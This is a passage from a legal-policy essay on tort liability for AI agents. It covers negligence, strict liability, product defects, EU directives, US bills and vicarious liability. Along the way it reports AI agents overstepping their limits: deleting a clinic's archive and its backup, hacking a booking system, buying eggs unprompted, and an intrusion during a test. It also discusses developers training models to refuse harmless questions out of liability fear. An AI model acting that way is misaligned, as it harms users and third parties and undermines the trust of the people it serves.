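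The hardest cases arise when a developer does all the testing it reasonably can and the agent still does something dangerous. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence cannot be applied to behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name the precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the system at all can be careless. He thinks a developer that defended itself by saying it had been unable to reduce a grave danger would invite punitive damages, which courts add to punish reckless or malicious conduct.

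This seems right for a developer that knew it was releasing something dangerous. It does little for the clinic if the firm took every reasonable precaution and the agent deleted the records anyway. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Negligence is clearly not adequate as a means of compensation in this case, because nobody was careless and so the clinic bears the whole loss.

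### Proving that the carelessness made a difference

A claimant who proves carelessness must still show that the harm would not have happened without it. The clinic can easily show this against the firm, because an agent without permission to delete the archive could not have deleted it. Against the developer, the clinic might have to show that another month of testing would have revealed the fault, and that the developer would then have fixed it or not released the agent. Even a well-made agent sometimes makes mistakes, as Herbosch notes, so the mistake alone does not show that better work would have prevented it.

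Omitting the $50,000 check raises the chance of the loss from 1% to 2%, so the check would have prevented half of the losses that occur without it. American civil courts ask whether the carelessness "more likely than not" caused the harm, and 50% is just short of that. A claimant with only these statistics could prove that omitting the check was careless and still lose.

Some courts avoid this result with the doctrine of *loss of chance*, which compensates claimants for the lost probability of a better outcome. In this example, the claimant might receive half of the $10 million. Courts use the doctrine mainly in medical malpractice cases, where it is often unclear whether a patient would have recovered with proper treatment. Herbosch would extend it to AI, and expects victims outside medicine to struggle if courts do not.

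Ramakrishnan thinks the courts are already more flexible than this. In a 1998 case, Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that a jury may find that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that type of accident more likely. In 1962 a court awarded full damages against a shipowner whose captain did not turn back for a missing sailor, although nobody had seen the man for more than five hours and a search might well have failed. Under Calabresi's rule, the claimant in the $10 million case would at least reach a jury.

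Not every judge is as lenient about causation, and those who are usually require strong evidence of carelessness. Some victims might not even be able to identify the agent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what each user does, but it has no log of what people do with copies they download. The victim of a cyberattack may then be unable to show which model the attacker used.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

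Despite these difficulties, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis of tort liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models that underlie today's chatbots and agents. One reason is that negligence covers more situations than product liability, which generally applies only after a commercial sale. The duty to take reasonable care also covers harm from a model that escapes during a company's own tests, that thieves steal or that its developer gives away.

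Negligence also takes account of benefits to other people. A model that finds flaws in software can help thousands of defenders and a few attackers. A developer that had to pay for every attack, however careful it was, might withhold the tool from everyone. Negligence can also give a developer a reason to be careful even when an accident would bankrupt it. A company worth less than a trillion dollars loses everything whether the damage is one trillion or five, so if it must pay regardless of care, it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller risk. Under negligence, extra care at least makes it less likely to have to pay.

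Ramakrishnan would change the law in two ways. First, he would widen the duty of care so that developers had to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate torts if a person did them. The cheated customer could then sue the developer of the careless sales agent. He does not want a general duty to avoid causing financial loss, or even to avoid enabling fraud, because that could make a programming teacher liable if a pupil turned to online crime. He thinks developers are different because they made the agent and its tendencies, and because many have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. He cites a partial precedent from 2023, when New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who committed the fraud.

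He calls the second change a *behavioral malfunction doctrine*. Normally a claimant has to produce evidence of what the developer did wrong, which can require expensive experts. Many qualified experts used to work for the AI companies or depend on them for access to models. Under the doctrine, a claimant could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness after showing that a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide or by doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The jury could infer that the developer either failed to run a test that would have revealed the problem or knew about it and released the model anyway. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

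This extends an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence usually causes. The court treats the agent's resemblance to a criminal only as evidence about its maker and does not put the agent itself on trial.

The doctrine would suit the case of the agent that allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a fitness class. It fits the clinic's case less well, because a human employee who used a valid password to delete what looked like an unwanted archive would not have committed a crime. Ramakrishnan also suggests defining a malfunction as behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety. This might help the clinic, but a court would have to decide what people can expect of an agent told to cut costs.

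### Whether autonomy hides the breach

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, are much less confident in existing law. They describe a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several others, which copy large amounts of protected material to write the report. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons, and the user gave only a general and apparently lawful instruction. In their view, autonomy becomes a "shield" for the humans because it obscures what they intended, what they could foresee and how their choices led to the harm.

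But their example is about copyright, and the rules that fail in it mostly require a deliberate act of copying, knowledge of the infringement or an ability to supervise it. Negligence requires none of these. A court can ask what limits the user or developer set without knowing why the agent chose each step. Ramakrishnan compares this to cases about human error, in which courts examine an employer's training and supervision without explaining how the employee's brain works. Mukherjee and Chang themselves propose a fairly similar remedy, in which courts would examine an agent's observable features, including its safety design, as evidence of whether the people behind it took enough care.

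Herbosch agrees with Ramakrishnan that negligence law can still work for AI, but he is less willing to rely on it. He thinks negligence is an appropriate standard for deployers, whose duty of care should be stricter the more they know about an agent's limits. He would in many cases prefer strict liability for developers, because when a developer has behaved reasonably, negligence leaves the loss with a victim who could have done nothing to avoid it.

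They disagree largely about who should pay for mistakes made despite taking care. Neither gives much support to the narrow claim. Ramakrishnan, the stronger defender of negligence, concludes that liability after the harm is not enough on its own, partly because it can discourage companies from investigating risks, and he calls for regulation before harm occurs.

### Europe's withdrawn directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier for victims to prove, while keeping the requirement of fault. As the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains, national courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. Under a "presumption of causality", courts would also have assumed the causal link unless the defendant disproved it. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence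 Liability Directive* notes that the proposal also included presumptions about breach.

These measures addressed real weaknesses. Disclosure could have shown a claimant which tests a developer had skipped. In the case of the $50,000 check, the statistics put the probability of causation at exactly 50%, so a presumption of causation could have decided it in the claimant's favour.

In February 2025 the Commission announced it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Euronews (2025) reports that some members of the European Parliament and some member states resisted, but the Commission confirmed its decision in July. The formal notice appeared on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

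People disagree about why the Commission withdrew the directive. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that it would have produced fragmented rules across member states. That objection had some basis, since the proposal left many important questions to national law, but withdrawing it leaves even more of them to member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American pressure may have contributed, because the announcement followed a speech in Paris in which Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation. But it adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. In May 2025 the Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary.

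A victim in the EU who sues for carelessness must now prove fault, damage and causation under national law, without the directive's help. Herbosch notes that some legal systems require close to 90% certainty, far more than the American standard. The EU's AI Act requires logs for some systems, but a log helps a claimant only if a court can obtain it. According to Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, the EU did adopt the directive's companion, a new Product Liability Directive, in October 2024. It spares victims from proving a producer's fault, but the clinic would still have to prove that a firm that only used the agent was careless.

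## Strict liability and product liability

Strict liability would compensate the clinic even if everyone had taken reasonable care. Economists who favour it often have a different reason, which is that it affects how much of a risky activity people carry out. A company can run each of its agents carefully and still run too many.

### Care and the amount of activity

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, developed the best-known form of this argument. Under negligence, a careful defendant owes nothing for the harm it still causes, so it can ignore that harm when deciding whether and how often to act. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because the view is nicer. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury treat the choice of route as careless. If the driver had to pay for every accident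 regardless of fault, he would take the long route only when he thought the view was worth the added risk.

Suppose an AI agent earns its owner $100,000 a year. If the owner takes no care, the agent causes expected harm of $150,000. Taking care costs $10,000 and cuts the expected harm to $95,000. Spending $10,000 to prevent $55,000 of expected harm easily passes the Hand test, so a court would expect the owner to take care.

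Under negligence, the careful owner spends the 10, owes nothing for the remaining harm and gains 90, so it deploys the agent. But society as a whole loses 5, because 100 − 10 − 95 = −5. Under strict liability, the owner also has to pay for the 95 in remaining harm, so it expects to lose 5 and leaves the agent switched off, which is the better result for society.

A court could in principle reach the same result under negligence by deciding that deploying the agent was careless. The court would then have to estimate the agent's value to its owner and the harm it was likely to cause. Under strict liability, the owner makes that calculation, and the owner usually knows more about both. This is probably the most practical argument for strict liability, though it is weaker for a new kind of agent, because the owner may know little about the risk. An owner who believed the remaining harm was 60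 would deploy the agent under either rule and would discover the mistake only when claims arrived.

### Benefits to people who don't pay

The agent might also help outsiders, for example by finding faults in free software that thousands of other firms use. If these benefits are worth 20, deploying the agent leaves society 15 better off. But the owner receives none of the 20, so under strict liability it still expects to lose 5 and leaves the agent switched off.

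| Rule | Owner's expected gain from deploying | Does the owner deploy? | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no outside benefit | 90 | Yes | −5 |
| Strict liability, no outside benefit | −5 | No | 0 |
| Negligence, outside benefit of 20 | 90 | Yes | 15 |
| Strict liability, outside benefit of 20 | −5 | No | 0 |
| Strict liability, outside benefit of 20 and a subsidy of 20 | 15 | Yes | 15 |

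The externalised-benefits objection is that strict liability makes a business pay for all the harm it causes even though it cannot collect payment for all the good it does. Ramakrishnan thinks the objection is especially strong for foundation models because they have so many uses.

One reply is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it causes should close. An English court took this view in 1880 of a traction engine whose sparks had burned a haystack. If the owner's profits would not cover the damage, the court thought, the engine was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". But vaccines are a serious counterexample. A vaccine also protects people who never took it, and its maker cannot charge them. Ramakrishnan thinks the cost of lawsuits probably drove some useful vaccines off the market. He cites the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that research and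 new products flourished after Congress shielded vaccine makers from liability.

A better reply, from Shavell, is to keep strict liability and pay the business a subsidy for the good it does. With a subsidy of 20, the owner in the example expects to gain 15 and deploys the agent.

Ramakrishnan answers that a developer also makes many smaller decisions about how its model behaves, and a general subsidy does not affect those. Suppose that answering a question about safe doses of a common medicine earns the developer 1 cent, is worth another 10 cents to the people who ask, and causes 4 cents of expected harm because a few of them use the answer to hurt themselves. Answering makes society 7 cents better off. But under strict liability the developer pays for the harm and loses 3 cents, so it trains its model to refuse. It collects the subsidy for releasing the model either way. Only a subsidy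 for specific answers in specific circumstances would change the developer's decision, and he doubts that any legislature will create one soon.

The objection depends on how large the outside benefits are. In the agent example, strict liability gives the wrong result only if those benefits exceed 5. A firm that uses an agent to cut its cloud bill keeps most of the benefit, so strict liability would probably distort its decision very little. The distortion would probably be much larger for a developer that gives away a model for security researchers, because most of the benefit goes to others.

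### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite. They often follow the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out the common law. The Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors that make an activity abnormally dangerous:

- how likely it is to cause harm
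- how serious the harm would be
- whether reasonable care can remove the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where people do it
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

These factors give mixed results for frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time). The possible harm is very serious, and developers cannot yet remove the risk by being careful. Nobody can reliably quantify how likely the harm is. The factor about place makes sense for explosives in a town but is of little use for software that runs anywhere. The value of frontier AI to the community is both large and disputed.

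The Third Restatement is stricter about how common the activity is, excluding any activity in common usage. It also requires a highly significant risk of physical harm that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects more developers, many of them outside the United States, to build models with dangerous abilities, so he thinks it will become harder to call such work uncommon. Much depends on whether a court describes the activity as training the most capable models, which only a few companies do, or as using an AI agent, which is already ordinary office work.

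Courts have also generally applied this rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In a 1985 case against a gun maker, Oregon's highest court held that the danger must lie in the activity itself, not in improper use. A developer could rely on this if a criminal misused its model, but its argument would be weaker if it was running the agent itself, as OpenAI was in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Even then, the victim's claim might fail because the cost of investigating an intrusion is hardly physical harm.

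A legislature could avoid these obstacles by listing the abilities that trigger strict liability. Designing new pathogens without human help would be an obvious candidate. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could draw the line clearly in less extreme cases. He compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws only in simple code. They differ in how much harm each is likely to do, and he argues that negligence law can weigh this more openly.

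### Weil's case and Henderson's

Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability at the frontier of AI development. Like Shavell, he thinks courts applying negligence ask whether a defendant should have taken some further precaution, but not whether it should have undertaken the dangerous activity at all. Both also think governments should use subsidies to reward any wider benefits.

Some case law supports Ramakrishnan's reply that releasing a system can itself be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug at all if it knows, or should know, that the drug is too dangerous to use. Judges excuse the truck driver's scenic route because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of releasing an AI system that carries a significant risk of harm nobody can predict.

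He seems to be right about what courts may do. But the drug case concerned a danger the company knew about or should have discovered, and Weil is most worried about dangers nobody could have discovered. A jury would have to weigh a model's whole value against a risk that experts cannot estimate, using evidence that mostly comes from the developer. Juries might do this well after an obvious disaster, but a developer deciding whether to release a model could not predict what they would decide. Under strict liability, the developer would at least know that it would have to pay if the model caused harm.

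Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, argues against applying strict liability to all AI harms, partly because AI activities have little in common. An AI-enabled treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot, so it would be odd to put both under a rule meant for activities like blasting with dynamite. A blanket rule would also cover quite harmless tools. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that makes sending emails much easier, which a criminal then uses to spread malicious software. Few people would want the developer to pay for the damage merely because it released the model.

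This is a good argument against a blanket rule, but it doesn't apply to a rule limited to the most dangerous systems, which is closer to what Weil proposes. Henderson would address possible catastrophes through legislation specific to each field. When an AI system causes harm without anyone committing a tort, he expects insurance to compensate most victims.

Insurance may not be enough for the clinic. If the clinic buys its own policy against lost data, it pays the premiums for a risk that the firm and the developer created, and the policy gives neither of them more reason to reduce that risk. A policy that the firm buys against its own liability pays out only if the firm is liable, which is the point in dispute. Insurance would therefore work better alongside strict liability than in place of it.

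Henderson's deepest objection is that no current theory of tort law can justify one set of rules for harm by AI and another for the same harm by people. Suppose a careful clerk and a careful firm's AI agent each delete a clinic's archive in an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Under a blanket rule of strict liability for AI, the clinic would recover its loss from the agent's mistake but nothing from the clerk's. It is hard to see why the clinic's rights should depend on whether a person or an AI made the mistake.

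A supporter of strict liability can answer that the rule need not mention AI. Courts treat dynamite differently from shovels because dynamite remains dangerous even when handled with reasonable care, and they could apply the same standard to a frontier model. This answer seems adequate for systems that could kill many people, but it does not justify strict liability for a cost-cutting agent. For the ordinary harms such an agent might cause, Henderson relies on negligence and product liability, which he describes as flexible doctrines that have long handled new technologies.

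### Three kinds of defect

Ramakrishnan mentions Operator, an early OpenAI agent that bought $31 worth of eggs with its user's credit card, though nothing in the user's instructions justified it. The loss was trivial, but the example shows a difficulty with product liability claims. They require a defect, and it is hard to say what kind Operator had.

A *manufacturing defect* is a flaw that makes one item differ from its intended design, such as a contaminated bottle in an otherwise safe batch. Copies of an AI model normally share the same weights, so a tendency to buy eggs would affect the whole product line. Ramakrishnan concludes that a model's bad behaviour is probably not a manufacturing defect. This is unfortunate for claimants, because product liability is strictest for manufacturing defects.

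A *design defect* affects every copy of a product. Under one common test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer. For Operator, that design might have required the agent to ask before spending money. A court then compares the cost and inconvenience of the alternative with the harm it would prevent, which is very close to the reasoning in a negligence case. Under another test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ramakrishnan calls this test arguably the only truly strict form of liability for design, but notes that claimants who win under it could often have won by asking the jury to infer negligence from the accident.

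A *warning defect* is a failure to tell users about a risk or how to avoid it. A notice that the agent may buy things without asking could have saved the user $31. But a warning can do little for third parties such as the clinic, which never chose the firm's cloud agent and had no reason to read its manual.

The externalised-benefits objection is weaker against liability for obvious malfunctions. A medical chatbot that invents plainly false information has malfunctioned, and a careful developer would probably have noticed the problem. If the chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, automatic liability might discourage developers from offering a tool that helps many patients. Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for obvious malfunctions, though he would prefer to reach the same result through his malfunction doctrine in negligence.

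Some scholars worry that if claimants don't have to prove carelessness, they will stop investigating it. Lawsuits have helped bring about car recalls, partly because the claimants' lawyers had to study the designs closely. The early cases against OpenAI offer some reassurance, because several claimants have alleged specific failures in safety testing. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of such failures can greatly increase what a jury awards.

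### *Garcia* and whether software is a product

Product law developed around physical goods, and American courts have often hesitated to apply it to software or to the ideas in a book. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss her product liability claim. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court ruled that the app could be a product and that the claim concerned defects in its design, not what it expressed.

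That distinction allows a claimant to challenge features such as weak age checks without asking a court to hold a company liable for ideas. It should be easier to apply to agents than to chatbots, because deleting an archive is hardly expression. But product law mainly covers injury and property damage and excludes most purely financial losses, and *Garcia* does not change that.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no higher court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow it, but they don't have to. The ruling is evidence that a product claim against an AI developer can survive an early attempt to dismiss it, which matters because the claimant can then demand documents from the company.

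### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) defines software as a product, including AI systems that customers access over the internet. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

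A product is defective under the directive if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still under its control. A developer that can change an agent remotely can therefore be liable for defects that arise after sale.

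The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have given similar help to people suing a business for using an AI system carelessly, even if the business had not made it.

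The clinic would gain very little from the new rules. Only natural persons can claim, so a clinic that operates as a company cannot. The directive also excludes purely financial losses and data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because of the missing records could claim against the developer, but would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

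The rules also do not impose full strict liability. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. Where it applies, the victim still bears the loss from scientifically undiscoverable dangers, the kind that trouble Weil.

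### The bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal product liability law for AI. Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

Under the bill, a claimant could sue a developer in four ways: for careless design, for careless warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for selling it in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". Only the last is strict liability, which would apply even if the developer had taken all possible care. Bexis (2025), a critic who writes for the *Drug and Device Law* blog, points out that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This omission may matter little for AI models, since their faults are usually shared by the whole product line.

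The bill's most important provision for AI agents may be its definition of design, which includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer could not easily argue that a dangerous behavior was outside the design because it emerged in training. The bill also counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so a customer cheated by an AI sales agent could sue, and perhaps so could a company that spent heavily investigating an intrusion. Negligence law often leaves both without a remedy.

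In the version of the cloud example where nobody was careless, the clinic would use the strict route and argue that an agent is defective if it mistakes an archive and its only backup for unwanted duplicates. The bill gives a court little guidance on whether that is right. A claimant who alleges careless design normally has to show a reasonable alternative, unless the design is "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define. The bill does not explain what a claimant must show under the strict route, so judges would have to decide how strict the law is.

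The clinic would sue the developer, because the firm would not be liable merely for using the agent. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Developers could not use their contracts with deployers to escape or unreasonably limit liability.

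According to Durbin and Hawley's summary of the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, claimants would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. States could keep stronger protections. Foreign developers would have to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers before offering a system there. The law would apply to any suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. That could help existing victims, but it cannot deter decisions companies have already made.

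The bill is not especially radical. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of it to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. But Henderson's objection to blanket rules does apply to the bill's scope, because its definition of an AI system would cover a good deal of ordinary software that makes recommendations.

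Other proposals take a similar approach. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes it as a move towards product liability. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill that would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its AI model unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The bill would bar companies from arguing in their defence that the model had acted on its own.

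Trahan's draft bill addresses agents more directly. She released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would make it easier for third parties, such as the clinic, to sue developers over harm caused by their agents, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports. Trahan published the text as a discussion draft, which invites comments before a bill is formally introduced. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

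The strict liability in Trahan's draft could matter most when an agent causes harm without being defective. Even a well-made agent will sometimes make an expensive mistake, as a good employee does, and a claimant who must prove a defect may then recover nothing.

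## Making companies answer for their AI agents as for employees

An employer often has to pay for an employee's expensive mistake, even if it ran the business properly. Several legal scholars want a similar rule for AI agents. The comparison is natural because companies set goals for both employees and agents, grant them access and leave many of the steps to them.

### How an employer comes to pay

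Suppose the storage firm in the cloud example had given the cost-cutting job to a clerk. The clerk finds a large archive that nobody has opened for a year and deletes it without checking for another copy. The clinic has to show that the clerk committed a wrong, in this case negligence, because a careful clerk would have checked. It also has to show that the clerk was doing the firm's work at the time. If it shows both, the firm must pay, however well it chose and supervised the clerk.

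Requiring a link to the job protects employers from paying for what employees do in their private lives. Under the Restatement of agency law, which Ramakrishnan quotes, an employer is not liable for "an independent course of conduct" in which the employee did not mean to serve the employer. A clerk who deletes the wrong archive is still doing the firm's work, though badly, while one who uses an office computer to cheat a stranger and pay off a gambling debt is not.

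A firm can be vicariously liable without being at fault itself, but its employee must have been at fault. If a clerk took every reasonable precaution and an archive was lost anyway, the clerk did nothing wrong and the firm is not vicariously liable. Vicarious liability is therefore stricter on employers than negligence, but less strict than strict liability.

### An agent that owes nobody a duty

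An AI agent is not a legal person, so it has no duty of care to breach, and there is no employee's wrong for the firm to be liable for. *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, written by the law firm Clifford Chance with the chief legal officer of the investment company SoftBank, argues that vicarious liability therefore fails by definition when no human agent caused the harm.

That would reward a firm for replacing its clerk with software. The security technologist Bruce Schneier asks why a company would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI were cheaper and excused the company from paying for mistakes. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Without such a rule, the clinic could still sue the firm for its own carelessness with the password, but it would lose the easier claim.

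A legislature can also easily defeat an argument from definition by changing the definition. Connecticut has already done something similar in contract law, with a statute that lets two companies' electronic agents form a contract even if no human knew about it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to people or companies without making the system a legal person, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat that conduct as intentional.

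### Judging the agent as if it were a person

Under the usual proposal, a court would ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a person had done it. If so, the company behind the agent would pay. In the original cloud example, a human clerk who deleted the only copy of patient records without checking would probably be negligent. The firm would then owe the clinic compensation, even if the manager's instructions and choice of password were faultless.

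The proposal helps the clinic less in the version where nobody was careless and the agent deleted both the archive and its backup as duplicates. A person who did the same would not have been negligent, so the firm would owe nothing.

Ramakrishnan doubts that limiting a company's liability to acts within the job, as the law does for employees, makes sense for agents. He imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies, starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. He thinks a court would have to stretch the existing rule to count this as part of the agent's job. But the rule's purpose may not apply here. An employer escapes liability for the gambling clerk because the clerk was acting for private ends and can be sued for it. The agent has no private life and no money, so excusing the company would leave the victim with nobody to sue under this rule.

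A more serious limit is that developers can lose control of their models. Suppose someone downloads a free model and runs it on a home computer, where it falsely states that another person is a convicted arsonist. The model is no longer doing its developer's work. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that trains a young person who later commits a wrong while working for someone else.

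### What counts as a careless machine

Comparing an AI agent with a person is easy when the agent does something flagrant. If an agent hires a hitman, a court can conclude that a person who did this would have committed a wrong, without studying the agent's error rate. Carelessness is harder to judge because a diagnostic model, for example, may produce an answer without any reasoning that a court could examine and call unreasonable.

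A court could judge the model by its overall record instead of by a single error. Suppose careful doctors miss 10 tumours in every 1,000 scans and the model misses 4, but one of those 4 is a tumour that any medical student would have seen. That miss would be careless on its own, but the model is safer than the doctors overall, so under this test the patient with the obvious tumour would receive no compensation.

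Ramakrishnan calls the difficulty of choosing a standard the baseline problem, and he thinks it will get worse. Once nearly all competent doctors use the same model for a diagnosis, comparing the model's error rate with theirs means comparing the model with itself. For some tasks there is no sensible human comparison. His example is a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and malfunctions, causing the house to burn down. A court could compare it with other AI systems, but would have to decide whether to include only those with the same design, computing power or kind of job. He sees no principled way to choose.

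This is a good objection to using vicarious liability everywhere, but it is weaker for ordinary office work. Courts already know roughly how a careful person handles files, payments and customer complaints. The obvious test in the clinic's case is what a careful clerk would have done. But a clerk could not have taken several hundred steps in an afternoon, and a court might reasonably expect an agent that fast to check more often.

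Ramakrishnan also objects that the question focuses on the wrong party. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model invented the answer, a court might compare the model to a professional who made something up. If it found the answer in a faulty database that its developer supplied, the court would have to ask whether the model should have trusted its developer. He finds it absurd that the developer's liability could depend on this rather than on whether the developer chose the database carefully.

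The rule could also distort developers' choices. A developer might prevent misuse by training a model to refuse suspicious requests, or by checking users' identities before giving them access. If the developer must pay for the model's own carelessness, it has a reason to prefer training even where identity checks would work better. Ramakrishnan accepts that a court could apply vicarious liability alongside negligence, which would fill many of the gaps but would not remove this incentive.

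### Wrongs that negligence misses

Ramakrishnan thinks vicarious liability is clearly better than existing negligence law at dealing with harms that are generally torts only when someone causes them on purpose. Suppose a shop uses an AI system to detain suspected thieves, and the system locks the doors on an innocent customer because its developer tested it badly. Wrongly confining someone on purpose is a tort, but negligence law generally imposes no duty to avoid doing it by accident. The developer did not mean to confine anyone, so the customer may have no claim against it. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole", and it also affects the customer whom an AI sales agent cheats.

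A court that judged the system as it would a guard could find that the system had falsely imprisoned the customer and make the company pay. Ramakrishnan nevertheless prefers to widen the duty of care, because vicarious liability would reach only those for whom the system was working, and not a testing firm that failed to notice the danger or a supplier of bad training data. That is a reason to reform negligence law as well, but it hardly justifies denying the customer the simpler claim against the company that ran or built the system.

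### Standards that don't depend on intention

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. They worry that companies could use AI to escape any rule that depends on intention. They answer that courts have long dealt with people whose minds they cannot inspect, and with companies that have no single mind. Courts can presume that someone intended the foreseeable consequences of an act, or they can ignore what the person was thinking and ask how a reasonable person would have behaved.

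They would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. A claim over AI would require only proof that the people who designed, maintained or used the program had been unreasonable, even where a claim against a human speaker would require proof of knowledge or recklessness. A company could not lower the standard of care by replacing a human with an AI system. For example, a firm that uses AI to manage clients' money would owe them the same very high standard of care as a human adviser would.

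Defamation law is one area this would change. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A language model that invents crimes and attributes them to a public figure doesn't know anything in this sense, so its maker might never be liable. Ayres and Balkin point out that the rule exists to keep people from censoring themselves for fear of a lawsuit. A program has no such fear, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

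But the company that pays does have that fear, so it might train its model to refuse questions about politicians. Ayres and Balkin reply that the interests of listeners don't protect a human who lies about a public figure. That is true of deliberate lies, but the demanding rule does protect a human who makes a careless mistake about a public figure, partly so that the public can hear what others have to say. Ayres and Balkin would remove this protection for AI.

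Ayres and Balkin also leave open whether a careful company should pay. They compare the company to an employer, which would have to pay for an employee's carelessness. But for defamation they reject the comparison between a model and a careless journalist, and treat the model as a product that its designers must make with reasonable care. A designer who took enough care would then owe nothing for the false list of crimes. Their answer to the problem of missing intentions is convincing, but anyone who wants to judge the machine's own care still faces the baseline problem.

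### Air Canada's chatbot and Google's summaries

Courts have sometimes avoided these puzzles by treating an AI system's words as the company's own. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page of the website said that customers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

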